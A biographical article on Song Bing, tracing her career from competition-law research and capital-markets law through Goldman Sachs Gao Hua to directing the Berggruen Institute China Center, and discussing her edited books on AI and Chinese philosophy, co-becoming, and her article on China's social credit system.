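# Song Bing: From Law and Finance to the Berggruen Institute China Center

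## What did Song Bing do before joining the Berggruen Institute?

Song Bing (宋冰) is a former capital markets lawyer and Goldman Sachs executive who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing. Song is her surname, and English-language sources call her both Song Bing and Bing Song. The investor Nicolas Berggruen founded the research institute in 2010, and it has centres in Los Angeles, Beijing and Venice.

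Most public information about Song's earlier career comes from short profiles. The Berggruen Institute's official profile, *Bing Song*, lists three stages without dates: academic and policy research, then "many years" as a capital markets lawyer, then "over a decade" as a senior executive with Goldman Sachs China. The Asia Global Institute at the University of Hong Kong used nearly the same wording in 2021, so both profiles probably derive from one text and their agreement confirms little. Her profiles name no university or degree; the closest is the World Economic Forum's *Song Bing*, which mentions a "legal and finance educational and professional background".

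### Legal research

Song's early research covered administrative law (how officials may use their powers, and how people can challenge them), competition law, and comparisons of court procedure between countries. The profiles list no titles, but one article matches Song's name, the field and the period. "Competition Policy in a Transitional Economy: The Case of China" appeared under the name Bing Song in the *Stanford Journal of International Law* in 1995.

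A transitional economy is one moving from socialist planning to a market system. Thirteen years after the article appeared, *China's New Anti-Monopoly Law* (Student, 2008), a note in the *Minnesota Journal of International Law*, relied on it to describe how Chinese industry differed from industry elsewhere and how little Chinese law covered monopoly.

Competition law is usually concerned with concentration, because a few firms that hold most of a market can raise prices or agree not to undercut one another. Poland had this problem when it began its transition in 1989, because its planners had left it with a small number of very large producers. Song's article described China as the opposite case, with industry spread fairly evenly across the country and no handful of firms dominating any one industry. This was also a result of central planning, because the Chinese state had favoured local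 self-sufficiency and each region had built its own factories. Student adds, from another source, that part of the reason was military, since Mao wanted every region to be able to carry on alone after an invasion. The push for local economic development after 1979 made the separation between regions worse.

According to the article, more than 110 Chinese motor manufacturers each made fewer than 10,000 vehicles, while Saturn, a single division of General Motors, planned to make at least 200,000 cars a year. In machine tools, the five largest American firms accounted for 69 per cent of national production and the five largest Chinese firms for 20 per cent. Japan's industries were also far more concentrated than China's. Student repeats these numbers in the present tense in 2008, which is questionable for data at least thirteen years old, although a 2002 news report quoted in the same note still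 gave a figure of 120 Chinese carmakers.

If this picture is right, the standard tools of competition law would not have fixed much of what was wrong. Breaking up large firms or blocking mergers does little for a country whose factories are too small and too alike. The waste came from regions investing in the same low-level plants as their neighbours instead of specialising, and barriers between regional markets kept those plants in business. The central government knew about these barriers and in 1990 issued a circular on breaking them down.

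China had no general antitrust statute in 1995. Its main text was the 1993 Act Against Unfair Competition, which agencies of the State Administration of Industry and Commerce had begun work on in 1987. Song found that, despite its name, the act barely touched monopolies and cartels. It dealt with false advertising, the unauthorised use of trademarks and the theft of commercial secrets. Legislators defended the omission by pointing to the laws on product quality and consumer protection, which they thought protected consumers well enough. Song replied that both are mainly product liability laws, which help buyers of defective goods but not buyers who pay too much because manufacturers have fixed prices.

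APEC's *Competition Law in China*, a 1996 workshop paper for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, reported that drafting of the country's first antitrust law was "going on intensely". The legislature did not pass the Anti-Monopoly Law until August 2007, and it took effect a year later. The drafters had trouble with "administrative monopoly", where a government body uses its powers to shut out competitors, the kind of barrier that regional separation tends to produce. A 2004 draft gave it a whole chapter, and by 2005, according to Student, a single general provision had replaced that chapter.

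### Law firms and Deutsche Bank

Song moved from research into practice. The Asia Society's *Song Bing, Secretary of the Board, Goldman Sachs*, a biography from about 2010, lists her earlier employers as the law firms Baker & McKenzie and Milbank, Tweed, Hadley & McCloy, and Deutsche Bank, where she was a vice president in the legal department of the Hong Kong branch. Both law firms are American in origin and work internationally. The biography doesn't date these jobs and may not list them in chronological order.

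A capital markets lawyer works on the sale of shares and bonds to investors. When a company first sells shares to the public, its lawyers review its contracts, licences, debts and lawsuits to find out what investors would need to know, and they draft the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. Other lawyers represent the underwriters, the banks that agree to sell the shares or to buy any left unsold, and negotiate the terms on which the banks take that risk. Both sets of lawyers deal with the regulator and the stock exchange, and both give formal opinions that the sale is lawful. Much of the work is checking, because a serious mistake in the prospectus can expose the company and its banks to claims from investors.

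*宋冰*, a 2023 profile in Chinese and English from the Chinese financial news group Caixin, describes this period in two slightly different ways. The English text uses the familiar "capital markets lawyer". The Chinese text calls her a practising lawyer in international financing and in mergers and acquisitions, which is broader because it includes buying companies as well as raising money.

Unlike the other two jobs, the Deutsche Bank post was in-house. An in-house lawyer has the bank as her only client and deals with the consequences after a deal closes, when a law firm's lawyer would move on to other clients. "Vice president" is a mid-level grade that many people hold at once at an international bank, and does not mean second-in-command. Song has said that she worked in Singapore as well as Hong Kong, but did not name her employer in Singapore.

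### Goldman Sachs and Gao Hua

Goldman Sachs could help Chinese companies sell shares in Hong Kong or New York, but the mainland Chinese market was closed to it. Securities business there required a licence from the China Securities Regulatory Commission. A foreign bank could not get one for a company of its own, but it could hold a stake of up to a third in a company that Chinese investors controlled.

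So Goldman looked for a partner. In December 2004, Goldman Sachs (2004) announced that the regulator had approved a joint venture, Goldman Sachs Gao Hua Securities. Goldman would own 33 per cent, and a new Chinese firm, Beijing Gao Hua Securities, would own 67 per cent. Fang Fenglei, a banker and former deputy chief executive of China International Capital Corporation, led the Chinese firm's investors, who included Legend Holdings, the parent of the computer maker Lenovo. The venture would let Goldman offer a wide range of investment banking services to mainland clients for the first time. According to Han Kun (2021), the law firm that later acted for the Chinese partner, the venture was one of China's first securities companies with foreign investment.

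The two similarly named companies did different work. Beijing Gao Hua held the full domestic licence and could broker and trade A shares, the renminbi shares of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The joint venture was set up to underwrite new A shares and bonds and to advise companies. On paper, Goldman owned a third of the joint venture and none of Beijing Gao Hua, but its mainland business ran through both. When Goldman Sachs (2021) told staff that it was taking full ownership of the joint venture, it described the units still at Beijing Gao Hua as "our onshore business units".

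In 2010 Song was board secretary and a management committee member at both Beijing Gao Hua and Goldman Sachs Gao Hua, and she was also a vice president of Beijing Gao Hua. The heading of the Asia Society page shortens this to "Secretary of the Board, Goldman Sachs", which is misleading because she was secretary to the boards of the two Beijing companies, not the board of the parent in New York.

The secretary of the board in a Chinese securities company is a senior officer who prepares the meetings of directors and shareholders, keeps the records and oversees the company's filings. The job at Gao Hua must have been more complicated, because the same person kept the papers of two boards. One company was owned by Chinese investors and the other jointly by those investors and Goldman, and a regulator monitored the separation between them. A lawyer with experience of international deals was an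 obvious choice, though no source explains why the companies picked her.

During this period, Song gave an interview to the China Boom Project, a collection of videos on China's economic rise by the Asia Society's Center on U.S.-China Relations. *Women Hold Up Half of The Sky*, dated 1 June 2010, takes its title from a saying of Mao's, and Song began by giving Mao some credit. In her view, Communist rule had greatly raised the status of women, politically and socially, and "certainly in theory". At work, she had noticed that colleagues in Hong Kong and Singapore, who came from across East Asia, tended to find professional women from the mainland strong-willed and ambitious. She attributed this partly to how the women had grown up.

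She was much less cheerful about the thirty years of reform. She believed women's position might have got worse. Employers in a market can choose whom they hire, and many avoided young women graduates because they expected them to marry, have children and be less productive for a few years. She had heard such complaints about both state-owned and private companies. An older male chauvinism was returning with prosperity, and families again expected women to do most of the child care and housework. She also mentioned stories of men who kept several wives or mistresses.

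Song referred to "broader data" but gave no figures, relying instead on complaints, anecdotes and her own impressions. She also acknowledged that the comparison with the Mao era was awkward, because hiring discrimination had not been an issue when there was so little economic activity to compete over. It is therefore hard to say how far the boom created the prejudice and how far it gave employers their first chance to act on it. The women she had worked with were lawyers and bankers at international firms, whose experience was the least likely to show what other women faced in the labour market.

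Her later posts at Goldman were more senior. SNF Nostos' *Bing Song*, a 2021 speaker profile, lists her as general manager of Goldman Sachs Gao Hua Securities and as chief operating officer and general counsel for Goldman Sachs China. The South China Morning Post's *Song Bing*, an undated author page, lists the same three posts. A general counsel heads a company's legal department, and a chief operating officer oversees its operations. The general manager of a Chinese company is usually its chief executive, who answers to the board for daily management.

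Caixin's English text instead calls her general manager "of the China business", which would be wider than one securities company, and omits the post of chief operating officer. Its Chinese text lists her as first general counsel and then general manager. This is the only evidence of the order, and it makes sense for a lawyer who moved into management. General manager of Goldman Sachs Gao Hua is probably the safer title, because two profiles give it and it names an actual company.

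None of these pages gives dates for the posts, so they have to be inferred from other facts. Song cannot have been secretary of the Goldman Sachs Gao Hua board before the regulator approved the company in December 2004. The 2010 biography doesn't list her as general manager, chief operating officer or general counsel. It would be odd to omit such senior titles, so she most likely took up all three posts after June 2010. How long she held each post is unknown.

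Ownership of the joint venture did not change while she worked there. As general manager, she ran a company that carried Goldman's name but was two-thirds owned by its Chinese partner. In June 2018, *Goldman Sachs Hires Veteran Dealmaker for China Investment Bank* (Chan, 2018) reported only that the Chinese authorities "have pledged" to let foreign firms take majority stakes in brokerage ventures. Goldman Sachs received approval to raise its stake from 33 to 51 per cent in March 2020 (Goldman Sachs, 2020) and approval for full ownership in October 2021. By then Song was at the Institute.

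When Song left Goldman Sachs, she did not move to another bank or law firm. In questionnaire answers reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Bing Song*, she said she was no longer interested in a "normal" professional life in law or banking. However, Caixin still listed her as a director of Goldman Sachs (China) in 2023.

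## How did Song come to lead the China Center, and what is her role now?

Song has explained her move out of finance only briefly. In her questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, she gave only two reasons, that she had lost interest in law and banking and that she was interested in "big issues". She listed her current interests as AI, ethics and governance.

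She enjoyed the work because she learned a lot and met thinkers from many disciplines, though there were "too many meetings at times". In her advice to women, she wrote that men had shaped the world for millennia and that people should question the result. She thought a calmer, less confrontational way of thinking, which she considered more typical of women, was "sorely needed". In her 2010 interview, while still at Goldman Sachs, she had worried about employers who avoided hiring young women. By the time of the questionnaire, she was more interested in what women might add to thinking about humanity's future, but she offered no evidence that women think differently.

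None of this explains how she met the Berggruen Institute, or why it wanted a lawyer and banker to run an academic programme. She had managed a foreign bank's joint venture with a Chinese partner, which was relevant experience because the Institute went on to set up a joint centre with a Chinese university. The Institute may have chosen her for that experience, but this is a guess.

### The Institute in China before 2018

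Nicolas Berggruen was interested in China before he founded his institute. He first visited in 1988, and in FT Chinese's *Interview with Nicolas Berggruen* (2021) he said his fascination with Chinese culture grew once he began spending time with Chinese scholars and philosophers in 2009. In 2012 he and Nathan Gardels, who helped him start the Institute, published *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century: A Middle Way between West and East*, in which they argued that populism and short-term thinking were holding back Western democracies. A Chinese translation came out in August 2013.

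At first the Institute worked in China mainly through other organisations. It had academic partners at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Fudan University in Shanghai, and a fellowship scheme started in 2015. It considered the Understanding China conferences most important. The conferences, organised by a think tank headed by the Communist Party theorist Zheng Bijian, the Chinese Institute for Innovation and Development Strategy, gave members of the Berggruen Institute's 21st Century Council access to Chinese political leaders, including President Xi Jinping.

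This was high-level diplomacy, and the Institute took part as a guest. A centre of its own would let it choose the subjects and pay scholars to study them.

### The agreement with Peking University

The Institute and Peking University announced their joint research centre on 11 June 2018. According to Peking University Education Foundation (USA)'s *Berggruen Institute and Peking University Announce New Hub for Research & Dialogue* (2018), the Institute committed $25.5 million to set up the centre on the university's campus. The centre would run a fellowship programme, hold lectures and symposia, and publish its fellows' work. The announcement did not specify how many years the money would cover or whether the university would also contribute.

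The centre was to study Chinese perspectives on global governance and on new technologies, especially artificial intelligence and gene editing. Berggruen thought these perspectives would help people see the world in a "less fractious and compartmentalized way". The university's officials had a slightly different emphasis, welcoming an international partner for research on technologies that would affect society. Their summarised remarks don't mention Chinese philosophy. The two aims are compatible, but a centre could do this research without doing much for Berggruen's aim.

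According to the announcement, the Institute had hired Song as director of the China Center to lead its research and fellowships in China and to form partnerships with major Chinese universities. She would also co-direct the new joint centre with a counterpart from Peking University, who was not named. She hoped the centre would become a global platform where leading thinkers from East and West could debate.

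The Berggruen Institute posted its own, almost identical version. It uses the name "Berggruen Research Center, Peking University" for the joint centre, where the foundation's version has "Peking University Berggruen Institute Research Center". It also includes the sentence about the 21st Century Council and President Xi, which the foundation's version lacks. Neither organisation explained the difference.

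### Two centres and an uncertain start date

The China Center is the Berggruen Institute's own operation in Beijing. It runs its fellowships and much of its research through the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University, the Institute's joint venture with the university. The Institute uses the two names loosely. Its *Beijing* page is headed "Berggruen China Center at Peking University", but the text underneath describes the Research Center.

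That page dates the start of the joint centre to December 2018. FT Chinese gives 19 December 2018 as the start of the China Center, which can't be right if that means the Institute's whole Beijing operation, because the China Center was already holding events a year earlier. The Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop* records that on 27 December 2017 the China Center and the university's Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences hosted a conference called "Humanistic Machines, Silicon-based Humans". The speakers were Chen Xiaoping, whose team built the humanoid robot Jia Jia, and the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. The December 2018 ceremony was presumably the opening of the joint centre.

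Song joined the Berggruen Institute between June 2010, when she was still at Goldman Sachs, and June 2018, when the Institute announced that it had hired her. If Caixin is correct that she founded the China Center, she was there by December 2017. According to her profiles, she spent more than a decade at Goldman. If she started there when the Gao Hua venture was approved in December 2004, she left in 2015 or later, but she could have joined the bank before the venture existed. A start at the Institute between 2015 and 2017 is much more likely than an earlier or later one.

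### What the director does

Descriptions of Song's duties come from official biographies, which can be expected to credit her generously. Around 2020 the South China Morning Post described her as responsible for the Institute's overall strategy in China, a wider job than managing one office. SNF Nostos added designing academic programmes and developing the China Center as an institution. According to Caixin's Chinese text, she also plans the direction of research.

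Song shares the leadership of the joint centre with Liu Zhe, a philosopher at Peking University. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Zhe Liu* lists him as co-chair of the Berggruen Research Center, probably the post that the 2018 announcement called co-director. It isn't clear whether he has held that post since the centre opened. He was also deputy chair of the philosophy department when the profile appeared. Liu works on Hegel and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, but he also writes about the ethics of AI and robots. In 2017 and 2018 he directed a project on Chinese standards for robot ethics.

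The joint centre now has three research themes. "Frontier Science, Technology, and Philosophy" continues the main interest of 2018. "Ancient Wisdom and Planetary Governance" keeps the earlier theme of global governance but gives more weight to tradition. It includes a conference series on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), a classical Chinese idea of a political order that includes the whole world. "Creative Futures" covers art and science fiction, which were not in the 2018 plan.

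Song leads some of the research herself. In a lecture at the University of Tokyo on 30 May 2025, she listed three continuing projects in the Institute's programme on frontier science and Eastern philosophies (Song, 2025, *Ideas for a Changing World*). One combines AI with Eastern philosophy, another connects symbiosis in the life sciences to the idea of co-becoming, and the third is about intelligence and consciousness. All three draw on Eastern traditions for new ways to understand people and their surroundings.

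A workshop from the joint centre's early days shows how this can work. According to the Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, sixteen scholars spoke at the event, held in late March, almost certainly in 2019. Chinese philosophers raised questions about the AI revolution, and AI scientists gave technical replies. This is a better design than putting the two groups on separate panels, because the scientists can correct a philosopher whose argument depends on a mistake about the technology during the event. The exchange also led to a book that Song edited.

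Public events are another large part of the programme. Fellows and partners have presented their research at more than 40 seminars since March 2019, in person and by live stream. Speakers in a separate lecture series, begun in 2020, have included the geographer Jared Diamond, the historian Wang Gungwu and the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer won the Institute's $1 million Berggruen Prize for thinkers in 2021, so his lecture fits the 2018 plan to bring prize winners to the centre.

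Song has also appeared in two episodes of the Institute's English-language podcast, *Futurology*. One was with the Buddhist writer Stephen Batchelor, and the other was with Brook Ziporyn, a scholar of Chinese philosophy who has also spoken in the Beijing seminar series.

### The fellowships

The centre influences research most directly through its fellowships, because it decides who gets time and support. During the pandemic the Berggruen Institute announced six fellows, including Chen Xiaoping, the roboticist from the 2017 conference. Li Chenjian, a neuroscientist, studied the ethics of gene editing, and Chen Haidan, who works on medical ethics and law, studied the social effects in China of devices that connect brains to computers. Another project was on how artificial intelligence might affect the human brain.

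These fellows met every month with the Institute's fellows in Los Angeles. Song argued at the time that people should discuss the implications of new science across cultures because it affects all of humanity. The meetings were a modest step toward that, but they brought the same people together repeatedly. In 2021, Berggruen told FT Chinese that the Institute had spent ten years promoting the coexistence of cultures while the world did the opposite, though he remained optimistic about the long run.

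For the 2026–2027 round, the Berggruen Institute received 200 applications from China and abroad between March and the end of May 2026. A review committee and the centre's Academic Advisory Council chose six fellows.

Two of them study the mind at Peking University. Luo Huan, a neuroscientist, will look for a biologically grounded way to judge whether a machine is conscious. Her laboratory takes part in COGITATE, an international project in which supporters of two rival theories of consciousness test the theories against each other. Tao Letian, a computational neuroscientist, plans a short history of cognitive science built around the homunculus problem, the mistake of explaining how a person sees or decides by assuming something inside the head that already sees or decides. Tao is concerned that AI models may repeat the mistake by reproducing intelligent behaviour without explaining it.

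Two more come from philosophy and religious studies. Fu Xinyi of Fudan University will ask what the Buddhist doctrine of Consciousness-Only, which treats the world people experience as a product of consciousness, can offer in an age of AI. Zhan Yiwen, a philosopher at Peking University, will study how people form and revise their ideas of what is worth pursuing as intelligent systems increasingly help them plan their lives. He has a second project on what philosophy could do for the AI industry and how universities should change how they teach it.

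The announcement doesn't describe the other two fellows' projects, but both work on AI. Cao Jianfeng is a legal scholar at Shenzhen University who specialises in AI safety and governance and was a researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese technology company, from 2015 to 2026. Tang Hao, a computer scientist at Peking University, builds systems that generate images and systems that perceive and act in physical surroundings.

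All six fellows work on AI in some way, and gene editing, which was half of the technology agenda in 2018, is no longer on the list. The centre seems most interested in using AI to explore old questions about consciousness and human agency. Only Cao focuses mainly on how to govern AI. The prevalence of AI may not reflect the centre's preferences, because by 2026 many applicants in any of these disciplines would probably have proposed something about it, and the Institute has not published the subjects of the 194 applicants it turned down. The selection was also very local, with four of the six fellows working at Peking University, the same number as in the pandemic group.

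### The centre in 2025 and 2026

Song and Liu signed the letter in the 2025 annual report (Berggruen Institute, 2025). The year's new projects covered consciousness across cultures, the "metaphysics of AI" (what kind of thing an AI system is), complexity, and ideas of immortality in the age of AI. The year also included a collaboration between quantum physicists, philosophers and artists, and a small exhibition about 1994 with a series of talks. Partner scholars and institutions helped start and organise many of these projects.

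The Chinese text, the Berggruen Institute's *博古睿研究院中国2025年度报告* (2025), has "conceptual re-engineering" in place of the metaphysics of AI. The term means deliberately revising a concept that no longer serves its purpose. The two names probably refer to the same project, since anyone who asks what an AI system is soon has to decide whether words such as "mind" and "agent" still fit. The Chinese name is more useful because it describes what the researchers would do.

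The centre also ran the second Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, on consciousness. Song and Liu reported many entries from scholars and the public around the world but did not give a number. They said the broad theme made judging difficult.

In March 2025 the centre moved into a restored historic building at 54 Yannan Garden, on the university's campus, which Song and Liu called its permanent home. Three Peking University professors, Wu Hong, Chen Dayue and Peng Feng, joined the Academic Advisory Council that year, expanding it from five members to eight. The council helps choose the fellows, so these appointments matter more than most committee changes, and they also tied the centre more closely to the university.

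The 2026 programme has continued in the same direction. By late November the centre's page featured a workshop on "non-human intelligence", an event on whether AI could improve humanity's ethics, and another on AI as something between human and machine. The physicist Carlo Rovelli took part in an event on the equality of all things, a theme from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*.

### Her titles and outside directorships

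Song has been director of the China Center throughout, but the Berggruen Institute promoted her from vice president to senior vice president between 2021 and 2023. The South China Morning Post's profile from about 2020 gave her title as vice president, as did the profiles that SNF Nostos and the Asia Global Institute used in 2021. By 2023 Caixin listed her as a senior vice president. She used the senior title in Tokyo in May 2025, and it was still on her Berggruen staff page in May 2026. Undated pages from the Future of Life Institute and the World Economic Forum have the lower title, most likely because nobody has updated them. The Berggruen Institute's president is Dawn Nakagawa.

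In 2023, Caixin also listed two outside directorships for Song, at the Beijing Yuan Dian Contemporary Art Museum (also known in English as the Yuan Art Museum) and at Goldman Sachs (China). The museum role suits the centre's growing interest in art. The Goldman Sachs role is consistent with her account of leaving banking, since a director need not work at the company day to day, but it means she kept a formal connection to her former employer for at least five years after joining the Institute. It is unknown whether she still holds either seat.

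## What has Song edited and written since the move, and what do the works argue?

Since joining the Berggruen Institute, Song has edited three books and a Chinese-language annual. She has also written essays about AI and an article on China's social credit system that drew an angry reply. Most of this work develops the idea that people are parts of a larger whole and are hard to understand apart from it.

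### *Intelligence and Wisdom*

Song edited and wrote the introduction to *Intelligence and Wisdom: Artificial Intelligence Meets Chinese Philosophers*, which CITIC Press published in Chinese in early 2020. The Berggruen Institute's press release, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, gives the month as March, while the Asia Global Institute and Song's own citation of the book give February. Springer published a shorter English version in 2021. Some profiles, including her Berggruen Institute staff page, mistakenly call the book *Wisdom and Intelligence*, and the Chinese headline of the press release also reverses the two nouns.

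The book grew out of dialogues and workshops that the China Center had organised since late 2017 for philosophers and AI scientists. The organisers asked them what is essential to humanity and how it is changing, what ethics should govern relations between people and machines, which human values AI should learn, and where Chinese philosophy should go next. Most of the seventeen contributors were scholars of Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism or Western philosophy, but they also included the roboticist Chen Xiaoping, who wrote about uncertainty in AI, and the AI researcher Zeng Yi, who wrote about a harmonious society of humans and machines. Seven of the contributors were current or former Berggruen fellows.

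Song condensed her introduction's argument in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Institute's magazine, *Noema*. The magazine's editors presented the essay as a report on the centre's seminars in *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, and much of the essay does summarise other people's views.

She begins by saying that many Chinese philosophers, like Western ones, worry that automation and data manipulation will weaken human autonomy and that life may eventually lose its purpose. Others dislike the eagerness to tinker with the human genome. Confucians are the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly could take over duties that Confucianism assigns to the family. Yet Song sees "much less panic" in China than in the West about AI as a threat to human existence, and offers three explanations.

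The first is that none of the three traditions puts people at the top of the universe. Classical Chinese thought places them between heaven and earth, as a part of nature that must follow its laws. Buddhism treats them as one of many equal kinds of sentient beings. Someone who never believed in human supremacy has less reason to feel threatened when a machine outperforms people. Daoist teaching already includes many immortals, and AI might be another kind of superior being.

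Her second explanation is a tolerance of change. The *I Ching* (*Book of Changes*), an ancient classic that influenced Confucianism and Daoism, describes reality as constantly changing, so uncertainty is normal and does not need correcting. In Buddhism, too, everything people perceive is impermanent. Her third explanation is self-cultivation. All three traditions hold that a good society begins with individuals who examine and restrain themselves, and Song infers that people cannot make morally sound AI until they are more reflective themselves.

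The first explanation can lead to either calm about AI or hostility to it. Song also says that because AI is not natural, respect for nature may require people to guide it and sometimes suppress it, and that many Chinese philosophers want this. She adds that many of the philosophers doubt that machines will ever surpass human intelligence. That doubt would explain their calm without Daoism, though the forecast has become harder to defend since she wrote.

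Song also concedes that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in industrialising China. If so, the traditions may explain the views of philosophers trained in them, but they are a poor guide to what other people in China think.

Big Think (2025) published an excerpt from the essay collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final* that names Song and questions her explanation. Some studies do find that China scores high on acceptance of robots and low on fear of AI, but the excerpt points out that early followers of the schools she invokes often condemned machines. The Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* warns against them. The book's introduction, *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, traces such worries to the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), when stories of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds made people fear destruction beyond human control. Buddhists, however, were among the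 first to adopt printing, so the excerpt does not describe the traditions as simply against technology. It concludes that Chinese attitudes are contradictory, and that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business and national interests.

The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* describes a talk at Song's centre in which a Professor Zhang argued that philosophers' disdain for technology had not stopped it from developing under any dynasty. Song summed up the talk by saying that ancient Chinese philosophies did not seem to have inhibited technology. If they had so little effect on inventors then, it is fair to ask how much they affect public opinion about AI now.

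The contributors also disagree with one another, and Zhao Tingyang does not easily fit the idea that Chinese thinkers are calm about AI. He called his chapter "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble". *The Bostrom of China*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, compares him to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about machines more intelligent than people. The newsletter translated a long essay in which Zhao takes that prospect seriously. Zhao later wrote a short book on the subject, which Zhou reviews in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

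Li Chenyang is much more welcoming of AI. The phrase "the end of humanity" in his chapter title refers to the end of the belief that humans are special, which he says Copernicus and Darwin had already weakened and AI will destroy. He retells a story from the *Zhuangzi* about a gardener who waters his plot from a jar and refuses a machine that could irrigate a hundred plots a day, because he believes clever devices produce clever minds and spoil a person's simplicity. Li thinks the gardener is right only if simplicity is essential to being human. He doubts that humans have any such essence, so he sees little reason to mourn the change. Li and another contributor, Yao Zhongqiu, also argue that AI systems could have a place in the Confucian moral order, as Big Think notes. Song describes Confucians as the group most alarmed by AI, but they also include some of its warmest supporters in the book.

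Song reprinted the introduction in 2023 as *Artificial intelligence and Chinese philosophers*.

### *Out of Anthropocene* and the annual

In 2021 CITIC Press published Song's second edited book, *Out of Anthropocene* (走出人类世). The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity is a dominant influence on the planet. Caixin gives a neutral English subtitle, "Philosophical Reflections on the Relationship between Humanity and Nature", but the Chinese subtitle expresses a position by referring to people and nature living in harmony. The book has received much less attention than *Intelligence and Wisdom*, and Song's profiles do not list its contributors.

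Song is also editor-in-chief of an annual that the Institute publishes in Chinese. On the same page, Caixin gives the annual's name as 萃领 in the English text and 萃岭 in the Chinese. Both are pronounced "Cuiling", so the romanised form "Cuilin" is missing a final "g". 萃岭 is more likely to be right, because its second character means a mountain ridge and its first sounds like a word for emerald green, which makes the name a pun on Berggruen, German for "mountain" and "green".

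### *Gongsheng Across Contexts*

Song edited her third book, *Gongsheng Across Contexts: A Philosophy of Co-Becoming*, with Zhan Yiwen, almost certainly the philosopher of that name who became a fellow of the centre in 2026. Palgrave Macmillan published it in January 2024, and it is free to read. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Co-becoming*, the book came out of a project that began in August 2021 and included three workshops, on biology and philosophy, on the concept of gongsheng, and on "planetary governance".

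*Gongsheng* (共生), read *kyōsei* in Japanese, is the Chinese word for symbiosis, in which organisms of different species live together in close dependence. Both languages also use the word outside biology, for a view of the world as made of beings that are embedded in one another and exist and develop together. The editors translate this wider sense as "co-becoming". According to the Berggruen Institute's Chinese announcement, the word is now so common in politics and business that people seldom ask where the idea came from.

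Song wrote the introduction, which Gardels quotes at length in *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming*. He co-founded the Institute, so this is not an independent review. Song starts with biology, where close study of symbiosis has made it harder to say where one organism ends and another begins. The mitochondria that release energy in human cells, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. She then finds a similar idea in Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought, and concludes that people should question the idea of a self-contained, autonomous individual and should care for other creatures and even inorganic things.

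The step from biology to ethics is the weakest part of the argument. Biologists also count parasites as symbionts, so two beings can depend on each other without treating each other well. The moral content has to come from the philosophical traditions, and the biology mainly makes those traditions seem less remote.

The catalogue record for Song and Zhan's *Gongsheng Across Contexts* lists "human-machine relationship" among the book's subjects. If co-becoming is right, people are still being formed by the tools they use. They make machines, the machines change how they think and behave, and they then make different machines. It would then be more useful to ask which changes from AI are good, and a mistake to ask how humanity can stay unchanged by it.

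Song compares *gongsheng* with convivialism, a movement associated with the French thinker Alain Caillé that also treats relationships as the essence of human life. Convivialists still accept what they call legitimate individuation, which allows each person to develop fully so long as this does not harm others. Song admits that the East Asian tradition, which took the family and the clan as models for government, is weaker here and has a "general shortage of intellectual resources" for defending individuals against the authorities. She thinks it could learn from the convivialists. The admission is serious because a philosophy that denies that people are separate gives them few grounds for refusing what the group demands.

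### The social credit article

In November 2018 the WorldPost, a partnership between the Institute and *The Washington Post*, published Song's *The West May Be Wrong About China's Social Credit System*. China had announced it would set up the system by 2020, and Mike Pence, then the American vice president, had called it Orwellian. Song thought the system was messier and "less sinister in its intent" than that.

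Song argued first that no single authority gave every citizen a score. A 2014 government plan had parts covering government, commerce, society and the courts, and she preferred to call the whole a "social trust system". Many of its measures targeted officials, and a national blacklist included more than 480 city and district governments. Under Supreme Court rules, travel bans were meant only for people who had defaulted on penalties or defied court rulings.

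Some later commentary supports her on the facts. A 2019 article listed on ChinaFile's *Social Credit System* page complained that coverage of the subject almost always contained "several factual errors and gross mischaracterizations". But the American site SOFREP repeated the account she had disputed. Its article *Washington Post runs an apology for China’s authoritarian government* said, without giving evidence, that a citizen's score measures loyalty to the party.

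The role of the courts is a weaker defence than Song suggested. Human Rights Watch's *China's Chilling Social Credit Blacklist* (2017) had already described a man named Li, who came off the travel blacklist after writing a second apology at a court's request. He then learned he was on another list, which stopped him applying for credit cards, and the court told him to apologise again. Liu, a journalist, stayed on the blacklist while the court demanded several times the usual price of a newspaper apology. He sued and got no response. Both cases went through the courts, as Song said they should, but the courts could keep changing their demands.

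Second, she argued that Western reports exaggerated how far the public and the government agreed on the local pilot schemes. Suining County in Jiangsu had graded residents from A to D and deducted points for unauthorised petitions to higher authorities. After a public backlash, the mayor apologised and revised the scheme. ChinAI's *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?* supports her argument with translated Chinese reports of public anger over the blacklisting of a teacher. SOFREP objected that protest against a policy does not justify it, which is true, but Song had used the protests to show that there was no consensus.

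Finally, she said that Chinese people expect their government to promote good conduct, as it has for thousands of years, and that fraud and unenforced court rulings had made many of them want a system that builds trust. SOFREP replied that every state enforces some idea of good behaviour. Fraud and unpaid debts might also justify a register of debtors, but they don't justify everything the pilots rewarded. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* reports that the city of Rongcheng gave 10 points to a couple whose son was serving in the army in Tibet, though it is hard to see how this makes anyone more trustworthy.

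Song acknowledged that the system could do harm, and mentioned students kept out of school because of their parents' scores. She asked for clearer goals and rules to restrain overzealous local officials, and wanted the central government to consult scholars and policy advisers. But she proposed no way for a blacklisted person to challenge the decision, the kind of individual protection she later found lacking in the *gongsheng* tradition.

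Song made a related complaint about Western perceptions in an opinion piece for the South China Morning Post around 2020. She wrote that educated Chinese associate America with greed and social division but still admire its entrepreneurial spirit, while Americans generally see China in "simplistic caricatures".

### AI as a companion

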